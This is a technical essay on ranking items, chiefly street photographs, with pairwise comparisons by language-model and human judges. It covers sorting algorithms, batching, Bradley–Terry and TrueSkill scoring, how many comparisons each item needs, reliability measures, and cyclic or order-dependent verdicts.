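Quicksort gains from batching because its comparisons with a pivot are independent of one another. In one test on encyclopedia entries, with one comparison per call, heapsort needed 225 calls to find the top ten of 100 and quicksort needed 245. With two comparisons per call, quicksort needed 127 calls, and with up to 128 per call it needed 13. Across all the tests, quicksort with batches of two made about 44% fewer calls than heapsort, which had needed the fewest calls without batching.

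Caching helps sliding passes because successive passes often compare the same neighbors again. Reusing the stored verdicts cut the number of calls by 46% on average. In the encyclopedia test, calls fell from 778 to 360, which was still more than heapsort needed. Neither technique helped heapsort.

Fewer calls do not always save time. The published timings for six collections average 25 seconds for heapsort and 28 seconds for quicksort with batches of two, even though quicksort made far fewer calls. Quicksort was clearly faster only with large batches, at about 5 seconds. The analysis leaves out price. A designer who pays a provider by the amount of text still pays for every comparison in a batch, so batching mainly saves time. Caching saves money, but it makes the first verdict on a pair final, even if a repeated query would have returned a different one.

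The choice of method usually made little difference to quality in these tests. One exception was Touché, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, where sliding passes scored 0.447, heapsort 0.332 and quicksort 0.268 with the same model. The keyword order they started from scored 0.442 on its own. Sliding passes seem to have scored highest because they changed this good starting order less than the other methods did.

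### Why quicksort can nearly double the errors

Quicksort makes few comparisons, but a single mistake can do a lot of damage to the ranking. In October 2026, Gui and Shen calculated the overall effect of such mistakes for a judge that has the same small chance of being wrong on every pair, independently of the other pairs.

Quicksort compares two photographs if one of them becomes a pivot before any photograph between them in the true ranking does. Otherwise, the pivot between them sends them to different groups and they are never compared. If the two are *d* places apart, they and the photographs between them total d + 1. Each of these is equally likely to become a pivot first, so the chance that the two are compared is 2/(d + 1).

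As in a single binary insertion, a wrong verdict then puts *d* pairs in the wrong order. Multiplying the chance of a comparison by the damage gives an average of

2d / (d + 1)

misordered pairs for each pair that the judge would get wrong. Neighbors always meet, and a mistake costs one pair. Photographs nine places apart meet in one sort out of five, and a mistake costs nine pairs, for an average of 1.8. The first and last of 100 photographs meet in only 2% of sorts, but a mistake costs 99 pairs, for an average of 1.98.

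In the raw verdicts on all pairs, by contrast, each mistake is exactly one wrong pair. If the judge is wrong with probability p, the expected number of misordered pairs after quicksort is approximately

p(n² + 3n − 2(n + 1)H_n),

where H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 100 photographs and a 1% error rate, this gives about 93 misordered pairs, compared with 49.5 wrong raw verdicts. The ratio is 1.87 here and approaches 2 as the collection grows.

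The formula is less accurate at high error rates, because several mistakes can affect the same pairs. It may also overestimate the errors with real judges, which tend to make fewer mistakes when comparing items that are far apart. If a judge made mistakes only between neighbors, quicksort would not multiply them.

But this comparison uses the raw verdicts, which a designer would turn into a ranking. When mistakes are more common, ranking by number of wins lets many of them cancel out. For 100 photographs and a 10% error rate, a rough calculation gives about 180 misordered pairs after counting wins, compared with 495 wrong raw verdicts. The formula gives about 925 misordered pairs for quicksort. So comparing all pairs can reduce errors by much more than a factor of two relative to quicksort.

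### What extra spending buys

*Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the price and quality of several methods using Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On 43 web-search questions, average quality rose roughly with the logarithm of cost, so each doubling of the budget improved quality by about the same small amount. The logarithmic curve fitted the data closely (R² of at least 0.95 for each model), but it is based on only a handful of methods.

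One method that used more comparisons was a version of quicksort with voting. After comparing an item with the pivot, the program compares it with two items from the opposite side. For instance, if the item lost to the pivot, it should also lose to two items that beat the pivot. If both extra verdicts contradict the first, the program moves the item to the other side. Unlike two-of-three, this method checks a verdict with new pairs, so it can catch a persistent error that affects only the comparison between the item and the pivot.

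Spending more usually improved scores in this study, but not always. Voting made quicksort nearly 2.5 times as expensive on the web-search questions and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.72 to 0.73. On a sentence-completion test, it raised Claude Haiku's score from 0.817 to 0.820, at a total cost of $741. On a medical collection, Llama's score fell from 0.570 to 0.540, but that test had only three questions.

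Zhao and colleagues also tried asking the model to order four passages at a time. A merge sort built on these small groups cost about a sixth as much as sliding passes over groups of the same size, with similar quality. With up to 100 requests running at once, GPT-5 mini took 59 seconds per question with the grouped merge sort, 580 with the grouped sliding passes and 37 with pairwise quicksort.

No method was best on every task. When the models ranked 200 basketball players by height, asking for each player's height separately worked better than any kind of comparison, probably because the models had memorized many of the heights. How safe a street looks is a judgment, not a fact that a model could have memorized, and the study tested no images.

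The researchers try several methods on a sample of 20 items, then either have a model choose the best ranking or combine the rankings that agree most. The better of these two approaches matched or beat the best single method in 10 of 15 combinations of task and model. The sample can also be used to estimate the number of calls needed for the full set, but this is hard to predict for quicksort because it depends on the pivots. The estimates were off by 2% to 33% for plain quicksort and by at most 7% for the grouped merge sort. A designer with a fixed budget would need to keep some of it in reserve when using quicksort.

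### Adaptive selection on a small budget

The best adaptive method in the tests by Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues comes from a 2017 paper by Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy. To find the top ten of 100 documents, the program divides them into ten groups and holds a knockout tournament in each. It then puts the ten winners in a heap, takes out the best and brings in the next-best document from the same group. Most documents drop out after a few comparisons, which leaves more comparisons for likely members of the top ten.

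The table shows nDCG@10 (out of 100) on two sets of web-search questions, with Flan-T5-XL as the judge. For the first two columns of scores, the judge compared each pair in both orders. For the last two, it compared each pair once, in random order.

| Total queries | Adaptive, both orders | Best sorting method, both orders | Adaptive, random order | Best sorting method, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
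| 100 | 30.1 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| 200 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| 300 | 66.1 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| 500 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

Adaptive selection had a large lead at medium budgets, but sorting caught up once it had enough queries to finish. Sorting also did better with only 100 queries. Because each pair was queried in both orders, the program could compare only 50 pairs, too few to finish the first tournaments.

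Part of the adaptive method's lead comes from stopping the other methods too early. Heapsort scored 6.1 with 200 queries in both orders, because it had not yet found the top documents, but it had the highest score of any method at 500. If the query budget may run out, comparing pairs in random order is safer than using a method that is useless until it finishes, because the program can count wins at any point.

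The adaptive method's advantage also shrinks when more of the ranking counts. When the researchers scored the top 50 instead of the top ten, sliding passes overtook it at 350 queries and led by 56.5 to 55.0 at 500. This adaptive method is therefore a poor fit for ranking all 100 street photographs, though it could help a designer find the ten safest-looking ones.

### Sorting images with a cheaper model first

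The closest test on images, *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025), keeps people as the judges and uses a small model to save them work. The model, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a description. To sort faces by age, *EZ-Sort* first uses CLIP to split them into a younger group, with a description such as "rounded cheeks, large forehead", and an older group, with one such as "defined cheekbones, mature jawline". It then divides each group again, usually through three to five levels.

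The program uses these groups to give each picture a starting Elo score, a rating used in chess to predict who will win a game. It then runs a merge sort. If two pictures' scores are far enough apart, the program picks the winner itself. Otherwise, it asks a person.

For 100 faces, this took 467 human comparisons. An ordinary merge sort took 582, slightly more than the 573 in the table above, which assumes that the program always splits lists in half. The paper also reports that people handled 31.2% of the comparisons, which would mean a total of about 1,500 comparisons, far more than a merge sort needs. So it is unclear how many comparisons the program settled by itself.

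The method also seemed to make people agree more with one another. When three experts ranked 30 retinal images by quality, Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.76 with EZ-Sort and 0.56 with an ordinary sort. But if the program settles the same pairs for every expert, their rankings will be more alike whether or not it settles them correctly, so the higher tau shows better reliability but not necessarily better validity.

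A later test suggests that the automatic verdicts were often wrong. *Dodgersort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026) simulated the human answers from the true ages of 100 faces, so every "human" verdict was correct. EZ-Sort's ranking had a tau of only 0.671 with the true ages, so about 800 of the 4,950 pairs were in the wrong order. An ordinary merge sort would have made no mistakes with the same answers. According to the researchers, CLIP can tell infants from elderly people but often misorders faces of similar age.

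Their new method trains a small ranking model on the human answers as they arrive and combines its predictions with those of several statistical models to decide which comparisons to automate. It raised tau to 0.844 but needed 72 more human comparisons than EZ-Sort. If EZ-Sort again used about 467, the new method used about 539, not far below the 582 that would have given a perfect ranking in this simulation.

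A designer could use the same scheme with a multimodal model in place of the people, but the savings would be small. EZ-Sort saved 115 comparisons on the 100 faces, which would cost about $1.60 at the roughly 1.4 cents per pair that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues paid for their street photographs. The method makes more sense when people settle the uncertain pairs, since their time costs far more.

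## How many comparisons each item needs

Most ways of choosing pairs give photographs different opponents and different numbers of comparisons. One photograph may win 9 of 14 comparisons and another 7 of 12. A program can account for the strength of the opponents by fitting a score to each photograph, and the number of comparisons then determines how precise the scores are.

### Fitting the scores

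The Bradley–Terry model gives each photograph a score θ and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A − θ_B) / (1 + exp(θ_A − θ_B)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An item that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so programs usually set the average score to 0.

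The program looks for scores at which every photograph's expected number of wins equals its actual number. It starts with equal scores, raises the score of each photograph that won more often than expected, lowers the others and repeats. Suppose a photograph wins two of its three comparisons, against opponents with scores of 0, 1 and 2. A score of 1.8 gives it winning chances of 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to two expected wins. If its opponents had scores of −2, −1 and 0 instead, the same two wins would give it a score of −0.2.

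A photograph that wins every comparison has no finite score, because a higher score always fits the results better. Software can prevent this with a small correction that pulls extreme scores back toward the rest. In their satellite study, Sarmadi and colleagues needed a tiny correction like this even though they had compared almost every pair.

Many studies of street photographs use TrueSkill, a rating system for online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel presented it in *TrueSkill(TM)* as a generalization of the Elo system. TrueSkill stores an estimated score and an uncertainty for each photograph and updates both after every comparison. The winner's score rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result is surprising or the score is uncertain. With the usual settings and no ties, two new photographs start at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. After one comparison, the winner has 29.2 and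 the loser 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2.

Graepel and Herbrich (2006) wrote that Elo, when set to give stable ratings, can take more than 100 games to reach a player's true skill, and that TrueSkill gets there much faster. This speed matters when players keep joining and need opponents immediately, but a designer who already has all the verdicts gains little from it. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the verdicts together, while TrueSkill's scores depend slightly on the order in which it processes them.

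### The standard error of a score

Suppose a photograph takes part in m comparisons against opponents of known score and wins each with probability p. Its number of wins has a standard deviation of √(m·p(1 − p)). Raising its score by a small amount δ raises each winning chance by about p(1 − p)δ, and therefore the expected number of wins by m·p(1 − p)δ. A chance error of one standard deviation in the wins thus shifts the fitted score by about

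√(m·p(1 − p)) / (m·p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(m·p(1 − p)).

This is the standard error of the score. The last column of the table applies it to two photographs whose scores differ by 0.5. At that gap, the judge picks the higher-scoring photograph 62% of the time.

| Comparisons per photograph | Standard error, evenly matched opponents | Standard error, p = 0.9 or 0.1 | Chance of ranking the two photographs correctly, evenly matched opponents |
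|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 73% |
| 22 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 86% |
| 99 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 96% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons. Lopsided comparisons provide less information because their results are nearly certain in advance. The last photograph placed by binary insertion, with six or seven comparisons, has a standard error of about 0.8 at best.

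In practice the program has to estimate the opponents' scores too. With randomly chosen pairs and the counts in the table, this adds only a few percent to the error. The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is a bigger problem when the judge is a model.

### The origin of "24 to 36"

Dubey and colleagues state in their paper on Place Pulse 2.0 that TrueSkill needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image for a stable ranking. They cite the original TrueSkill work for this and did not test it. They estimated that this would take 1.2 to 1.9 million comparisons per question. After 33 months, they had an average of only 3.35 comparisons per image for each question. They instead trained a neural network to predict the winner of a pair from the images.

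The figure may go back to Microsoft's guidance for game developers, though no source confirms the connection. Microsoft says TrueSkill needs at least 12 games to identify a player's skill in two-player games, and that the actual number can be up to three times higher, or 36. If the figure does come from there, a standard for ranking streets began as a rule of thumb for matching players. Microsoft adds that the number depends partly on whether well-matched opponents are available, which fits the standard-error formula.

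### The test behind 22 and 12

Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the minimums in *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception*. They had 309 university students judge 90 street images from Lima, Amsterdam and Athens for the six Place Pulse qualities. In some questions the students rated an image on a five-point scale, and in others they chose between two images or answered "equal". Each image received about 63 ratings and about 92 comparisons for each quality.

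To test stability, they drew two separate sets of votes, each with the same number of votes per image, calculated scores from each set and squared the correlation between them. They repeated this 200 times for each number of votes and called the scores robust when the squared correlation reached 0.8. The number of votes needed differed among the six qualities.

| Scoring method | Votes per image, fastest quality | Votes per image, slowest quality |
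|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 12 | 19 |
| Q score, from comparisons | 22 | 29 |
| TrueSkill, from comparisons | 29 | 37 |

The Q score starts with an image's share of wins, then goes up if the images it beat won often and down if the images it lost to lost often. The recommended minimums of 12 and 22 comparisons per image are based on beauty, the quality whose scores converged fastest. Meeting the threshold for all six qualities takes 29 comparisons per image with the Q score. TrueSkill converged more slowly than the simple Q score formula, despite its reputation for speed.

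Each comparison counts for two images, so 22 comparisons per image take slightly fewer queries than 12 ratings per image. For 100 photographs, the comparisons take 1,100 queries and the ratings take 1,200. However, the students took longer to compare a pair than to rate a single image.

Gu and colleagues checked the result on a second set of votes, from 1,000 residents of five continents, and found similar threshold ranges of 20 to 36 for the Q score and 27 to 34 for TrueSkill. This support is weaker than it seems because splitting the votes left at most 15 per image in each half, so they had to extrapolate every threshold from a fitted curve.

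The threshold is also not very strict. A squared correlation of 0.8 means a correlation of 0.89. If the scores follow a bell curve, two rankings with that correlation have a Kendall's tau of about 0.70 and disagree on 15% of pairs. For 100 photographs, they disagree on about 730 of the 4,950 pairs.

### Why the spread of scores matters

The number of comparisons needed to reach any such threshold depends on how much the items differ. If the true scores have a variance of σ² and each set of votes gives a standard error of SE, the correlation between the two sets is about

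r = σ² / (σ² + SE²).

For r to reach 0.89, SE² must be at most about 12% of σ². The next table gives rough results for randomly chosen pairs in a Bradley–Terry model.

| Variance of the scores | Chance that a photograph one standard deviation above average beats an average one | Comparisons per photograph for a squared correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | about 80 |
| 1 | 73% | about 50 |
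| 2 | 80% | about 30 |
| 4 | 88% | about 20 |

Gu and colleagues' minimum of 22 comparisons per photograph applies to a collection they deliberately chose to vary widely, with some scenes mostly buildings and others mostly vegetation or road. For 100 photographs of similar suburban streets, 22 comparisons each would probably be far too few.

### Scale separation reliability

Teachers and examiners also rank work by comparing pairs, and they usually report a measure called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores is real:

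reliability = (variance of fitted scores − average squared standard error) / variance of fitted scores.

If the fitted scores have a variance of 1.8 and the average squared standard error is 0.28, reliability is (1.8 − 0.28) / 1.8, or 0.84. A designer on a budget can calculate this without a second round of judging.

But it can be too high. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma report in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* that earlier research found this when a program chose pairs adaptively and when raters disagreed about which items were better. It may also happen when the true scores are close together.

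The cause of the adaptive problem is not settled, but an extreme case suggests one. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, the photographs have no real order. A program that matches winners with winners and losers with losers, as many chess tournaments do, will still produce a clear-looking ranking. A photograph that wins early by luck then meets other lucky winners, and beating them raises its fitted score more than beating random opponents would. The fitted scores spread out, while the standard errors stay fairly small because the opponents look evenly matched. The formula then gives a substantial reliability when the true figure is zero. Binary insertion also chooses pairs from earlier results, so the same caution applies to scores fitted to its comparisons.

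Pooling the verdicts of several judge models could cause the second problem, since the models may have different preferences.

Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per item, whereas an earlier review of studies suggested 12 to 37. They ran simulations with randomly chosen pairs and known true scores, and looked for the number of comparisons per item at which the reliability measure rarely exceeded the true reliability or fell more than 0.10 below it. That number was 41 in the hardest case, with 20 items and a variance of 0.5. With 100 items, it was 28 for a variance of 0.5 and 17 to 19 for variances of 1 to 3.

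These numbers indicate when a designer can trust the reliability estimate, but the ranking itself can be accurate after fewer comparisons, or poor after 41 if the items are very similar.

### Counts in image studies

Researchers who use models to rank images have mostly either reused an existing number of comparisons per image or compared every pair. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared each street photograph with 40 others because they had used that number in their survey of people, and they did not report testing any other number.

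They also scored the photographs differently for the model than for the volunteers. In the survey, a photograph gained a point for each win, lost one for each loss and got zero when the volunteer couldn't compare the two. In the model's comparisons, a photograph gained a point for each win and nothing otherwise, so one on which the model often answered "Unable to compare" scored as low as one that often lost.

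Even with 40 opponents, a photograph's score depends a good deal on which ones are drawn. A photograph that the model prefers to half of the collection will win 20 of its 40 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 wins. If the win counts ran from near 0 to near 40, that standard deviation is about 0.8 points on the study's ten-point scale. GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.59 points in Chengdu, so the random draw of opponents could explain much of that gap. Each photograph also served as an opponent in about 40 other comparisons, which the published formula seems to leave out. Counting them would have reduced the chance error by about 30% without extra queries.

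Sarmadi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all pairs of their 608 satellite images. Even after dropping the pairs that still failed after one retry, they had about 519 comparisons per image, so chance error was tiny and more comparisons would not have helped. Yet the ranking had a correlation of only 0.56 with wealth measured on the ground, compared with 0.78 for a neural network trained on such data. Some of the shortfall comes from the survey, which shifts the locations of villages to protect privacy, but the network faced the same problem.

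The fitting method made some difference even with this much data. The ranking from the best of three methods contradicted 4.7% of the individual results, and the ranking from the worst contradicted 10.9%.

*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (Beneduce, Lepri and Luca, 2025) tested whether four models could label Place Pulse images as safe or unsafe. It used only images with at least 22 human safety votes, which left 1,530 of the original 110,988. This minimum applied only to the human votes, because the models judged one image at a time. The paper cites Gu and colleagues as showing that TrueSkill scores become stable at about 22 comparisons, but 22 was the figure for the Q score. TrueSkill, which produced the paper's labels, needed at least 29.

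Studies can also differ in what they count as a comparison. In *SAVOIAS*, Saraee, Jalal and Betke (2018) ranked images by visual complexity using 40 comparisons per image for most categories, 70 for art and 99 for one style of abstract painting. They set these numbers by how hard they expected each category to be. Five people judged every pair, so 40 comparisons meant 200 votes per image.

### Whether human minimums apply to a model

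A model may need fewer comparisons than people do to reach the threshold of 0.8, because its answers change less when a question is repeated. When Gu and colleagues' students answered the same questions again ten days later, the typical agreement with their earlier answers on pairs was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. If students rarely answered "equal", the typical student changed about one choice in five. The image judges that Mehmood and colleagues tested changed about 8% of their verdicts on overall quality from one run to the next.

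Temperature alone can change how many comparisons each item needs. If the verdict is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every difference in score and so quadruples the variance of the scores. If the variance rises from 0.5 to 2, the comparisons needed fall from about 80 to about 30. The judge's preferences don't change, so its ranking will be easier to reproduce but no closer to what people think.

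When people judge the items, additional votes usually come from additional people. One student may find a tree-lined street pleasant while another worries about who is behind the trees, and averaging over many students brings the score closer to the group's view. Collecting more verdicts from one model brings the score closer to that model's average judgment, including its persistent errors.

The models in the study by Beneduce and colleagues shared a strong bias toward answering "safe". People's votes put 51% of the images in the unsafe half, but the models called only 5.5% to 25% unsafe. When all four models agreed on a wrong answer, it was almost always "safe". Pairwise comparison would cancel out a bias that raised every photograph's safety rating equally, but not a bias toward particular features.

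One way to try to restore the variety is to ask the model to answer as different people. GPT-5.1 called 24.5% of images unsafe when prompted to answer as a man and 46.5% when prompted to answer as a woman. The order of the cities also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the woman's role and no role. But the researchers had no separate votes from men and women to check these answers against, and they warn against treating the roles as substitutes for real respondents.

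Suppose a model's persistent errors shift each photograph's score away from the human one by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. With evenly matched opponents, the total error is about 0.76 after 12 comparisons, 0.66 after 22, 0.60 after 36 and 0.54 after 99. More comparisons cannot bring it below 0.5. Going from 12 to 22 comparisons reduces the error more than going from 36 to 99, which takes over six times as many additional comparisons.

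Errors that affect only one pair average out if each photograph is compared with enough others, but repeating the same pair doesn't reduce them. If a program compares a photograph with 12 others three times each and enters all 36 verdicts separately, the formula gives a standard error of 0.33. But if two runs disagree on only 8% of evenly matched pairs, three verdicts on a pair carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, and the standard error is really about 0.55. Any minimum should therefore be set as the number of different photographs each one is compared with, not the number of queries.

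### What to measure in a pilot

A designer can find a suitable number of comparisons per item for a particular model and collection by running Gu and colleagues' test on a random sample. The sample has to be random because one chosen for variety would make the scores look more spread out and the estimated minimum number of comparisons too low.

With 50 photographs, comparing every pair once in random order takes 1,225 queries, and each photograph appears in 49 of them. The program splits the pairs at random into two halves, fits scores to each half separately and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. No pair should appear in both halves, because a consistent model would give the same answer both times and raise the correlation.

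The formula for r implies that r / (1 − r) grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so the designer can estimate how many comparisons a higher correlation requires. Each half here has about 24 comparisons per photograph. If the halves correlate at 0.75, the ratio is 3. A correlation of 0.89 requires a ratio of about 8.5, which takes 24 × 8.5 / 3, or 68 comparisons per photograph.

This measures only reliability. To measure validity, the designer also needs human choices on, say, 200 of the pairs, preferably from several people per pair. The program can fit rankings to 6, 12, 24 and 49 comparisons per photograph and check what share of the human choices each ranking matches. If the share stops rising after 12, the remaining mismatches come mostly from persistent errors or from disagreement among the people. A better question or a different judge might then help, but more comparisons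 won't. With 200 pairs, the share has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so small gains will be hard to see.

The pilot should also record how many comparisons each photograph loses to refusals, unreadable replies or the agreement rule, because only settled comparisons count toward a minimum. In the satellite study, the worst-affected image lost 55% of its comparisons. At that rate, a photograph would need about 49 attempts to reach 22 settled comparisons.

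## Contradictory verdicts across pairs and the division of a query budget

Repeating a query shows how often the verdict on one pair changes, but not whether the verdicts on different pairs are consistent with each other. Suppose the judge prefers a market street to a park path, the park path to a car park, and the car park to the market street. These verdicts form a cycle, so any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of them. A judge can produce the same cycle every time the queries are repeated.

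It could happen, for example, if the judge always preferred the photograph that was better on at least two of three features.

| Place | Lighting | Cleanliness | Open view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Market street | Park path | Car park |
| Middle | Park path | Car park | Market street |
| Worst | Car park | Market street | Park path |

The market street beats the park path on lighting and view, the park path beats the car park on lighting and cleanliness, and the car park beats the market street on cleanliness and view. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that such cycles are widespread in language model test results when the better model of a pair is the one that wins on most measures, such as accuracy, speed and output length.

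Preferences that form no cycle can also conflict with every possible set of scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, A should then beat C 69% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three figures, though the obvious ranking is still A, B, C. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) separate the part of the data that scores can explain from a cyclic part. They note that a cyclic part makes contradictory preferences likely but not certain.

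### Counting cycles

If the judge tosses a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples are cyclic, because three verdicts can come out in eight ways and two of those are cycles. If the judge is right with probability p on every pair, independently, the chance that a triple is cyclic is

p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p).

The verdicts on three items form a cycle when only the verdict on the best and worst items is wrong, or when only that verdict is right. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would make 9% of triples cyclic.

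A program that has compared every pair can count the cycles from the win totals. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and an item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. The number of cyclic triples among n items is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

In 1940, Kendall and B. Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. For a large collection, the coefficient is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic.

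Binary insertion never finds a cycle, because it skips every pair whose order earlier results imply. With the three photographs above, it would compare two of them and then compare the third with the winner. In this cycle, the third photograph always beats that winner, so the program puts whichever photograph it inserts last at the top and never compares it with the loser.

*When Spatial Reasoning Goes in Circles* (2026), a workshop study of depth judgements, calculates that about 68% of the verdicts on all pairs of 20 objects are redundant if the judge is consistent. It suggests saving those queries by using binary insertion. But the redundant queries are also the ones that could expose a cycle. (The study says that this takes 61 queries for 20 objects, but no method can guarantee a full order in fewer than 62, and binary insertion can need 69.)

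### Cycles in depth judgements

The same study showed computer-generated scenes to five models from 2024 and asked once about every pair of objects in a scene, including which object was closer to the viewer. Both objects were in one picture, so the task differs slightly from comparing two photographs.

| Model | Cyclic triples, ten objects | Correct depth verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.84% | 71.2% |
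| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.2% | 67.8% |
| InternVL2-40B | 8.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 18.42% | 43.7% |

The number of objects is uncertain because the scene description lists no scene with ten objects and the text also gives 3.84% for twelve objects.

Models with fewer cycles were more accurate here and did better on four other tests of spatial reasoning. But a model with few cycles could still be wrong often. If GPT-4o's errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, about 20% of triples would have been cyclic. Instead, more than 98% of its depth verdicts fitted a single order. Since only 71.2% were correct, that order must have been wrong for roughly a quarter of the pairs. A judge that always followed the same faulty rule could make many mistakes without producing any cycles. The researchers suggest that models may take larger objects, or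 objects lower in the picture, to be closer.

The models were first asked to rank all the objects from closest to furthest, and they then answered the pairwise questions to match. This removed more than 95% of the cycles but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The study concludes that the models already had enough information to produce a consistent order. That may be true, but the drop in cycles does not establish it, because answers copied from a list cannot contradict one another even if the list is wrong.

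### Cycles and agreement between runs

A judge whose verdicts contain many cycles can still produce a stable ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small text models compare households seeking homeless services and patients arriving at an emergency department. They counted cycles within a run and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings from two runs, each using its own random 40% of the pairs.

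No model was clearly best on both measures. Among 698 families, Llama 3 8B produced a smaller share of cyclic triples than Qwen2.5 7B (about 3.3% compared with 5.2%), but its rankings agreed less between runs (a tau of 0.88 compared with 0.93). If Qwen's contradictions were mostly persistent, they would have affected both of its rankings in the same way. For the emergency patients, the three models' taus differed by only about 0.002, too little to choose between them.

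Pokharel and colleagues recommend estimating the cycle rate from a sample of 30 items before running a full ranking. This takes 435 queries and covers 4,060 triples, although the triples share pairs and so provide less information than 4,060 independent triples would. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as Pokharel and colleagues enlarged their samples. This would be expected for any judge, because they drew each sample at random from the same collection. The result supports using a random sample to estimate the cycle rate. It doesn't show what causes the cycles, although they took it as evidence that the models' errors did not follow a Bradley–Terry pattern.

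Their advice on low consistency is also too strong. They write that no amount of additional data will fix it, but a steady judge whose rankings vary between runs needs more comparisons. Extra data helped in their own simulations, where all the cycles came from chance. At a consistency of 0.5, tau between runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to about 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons. With one query per pair, a cycle may be due to chance or to persistent preferences, and only repeated queries can show which. They acknowledge that a count of cycles cannot detect a judge with a consistent bias.

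### Order effects among six answers

Feng and colleagues used a measure of contradictions that includes order effects. Thirteen text judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing each of the 15 pairs in both orders. The researchers found the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, needed 1.09 changes per question when the answers came from six models of differing ability, and 4.08 on the harder set, where one model wrote all six. Most of these changes came from verdicts that differed when the order of the two answers was swapped. On the harder set, 25% of pairs had such conflicts, or 3.75 per question. Each needs at least one change, which leaves at most 0.33 changes per question for contradictions between pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, verdicts conflicted between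 the two orders on 43.6% of the harder pairs, which accounts for at least 6.54 of its 6.70 changes per question.

The small remainders do not prove that each judge's verdicts reflect a coherent ranking for each question. A pair with conflicting verdicts requires the same number of changes whichever item is ranked higher, so when a judge has many conflicts, it is easier to find a ranking that fits its other verdicts. People did no better than the best judges. On a sample of the harder questions, the verdicts of 20 graduate students needed 6.52 changes per question, about 4.98 of which are explained by conflicts between orders. However, different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreements between people.

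Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs, as with the three streets. When a judge wrote its criteria once per question and used them for every pair, conflicts between orders fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. Most of the changes had come from order conflicts, so this is only indirect evidence that fixed criteria prevent cycles. A designer ranking streets can easily try this by putting the same list of criteria in every prompt.

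### Repeated queries or new opponents

If each of n items faces m opponents and each pair is queried k times, a ranking takes nmk/2 queries. For 100 photographs with 22 opponents each, the total is 1,100 queries at k = 1 and 2,200 at k = 2. Those 2,200 queries could instead give each photograph 44 opponents, with one query per pair.

If repeated verdicts were independent, the two plans would be equally good for fitting a ranking. Each photograph gets 44 verdicts under either plan, and its score would have a standard error of about 0.30 against evenly matched opponents.

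Errors specific to one pair favor new opponents. Let u be the variance that such errors add to a verdict, and v the variance from chance. The variance of a photograph's average result is then

u/m + v/(mk).

For a given number of queries, mk is fixed, so the second term is the same under every plan. The first term is smallest when m is as large as possible, which means one query per pair.

The difference can be large. Suppose two runs disagree on 8% of evenly matched pairs, about the average rate for overall quality among the image judges that Mehmood and colleagues tested. A verdict on such a pair has a variance of 0.25. Chance accounts for 0.04 of this (half the disagreement rate), and persistent preferences account for the other 0.21.

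| Plan for 100 photographs | Queries | Standard error of a score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 opponents, one query each | 1,100 | 0.43 |
| 22 opponents, two queries each | 2,200 | 0.41 |
| 44 opponents, one query each | 2,200 | 0.30 |

Repeating every query doubles the number of queries and barely reduces the error. Verdicts on evenly matched pairs probably change between runs more often than average, which makes repeats more useful for those pairs. But even if two runs disagreed on 30% of them, the standard error with two queries per pair would be 0.36. With or without repeats, the results still include any bias that affects a photograph against every opponent, such as a preference for evening light.

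Querying the same pair again in reverse order sometimes reduces the total error more than comparing the item with a new opponent. When the two orders usually agree, the second verdict partly duplicates the first. The reversed query is the better choice when the orders conflict on more than half of evenly matched pairs, because their errors then tend to cancel out. GPT-4V exceeded this threshold in tests by Zhu and colleagues, with conflicting verdicts on 58% and 67% of the closely matched pairs of distorted images.

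### Why repeats are worth more in a sort

In binary insertion, later comparisons don't average out a mistake, and the designer can't add new opponents, because the method determines which pair comes next. The only way to use more of the query budget on a decision is to repeat the query.

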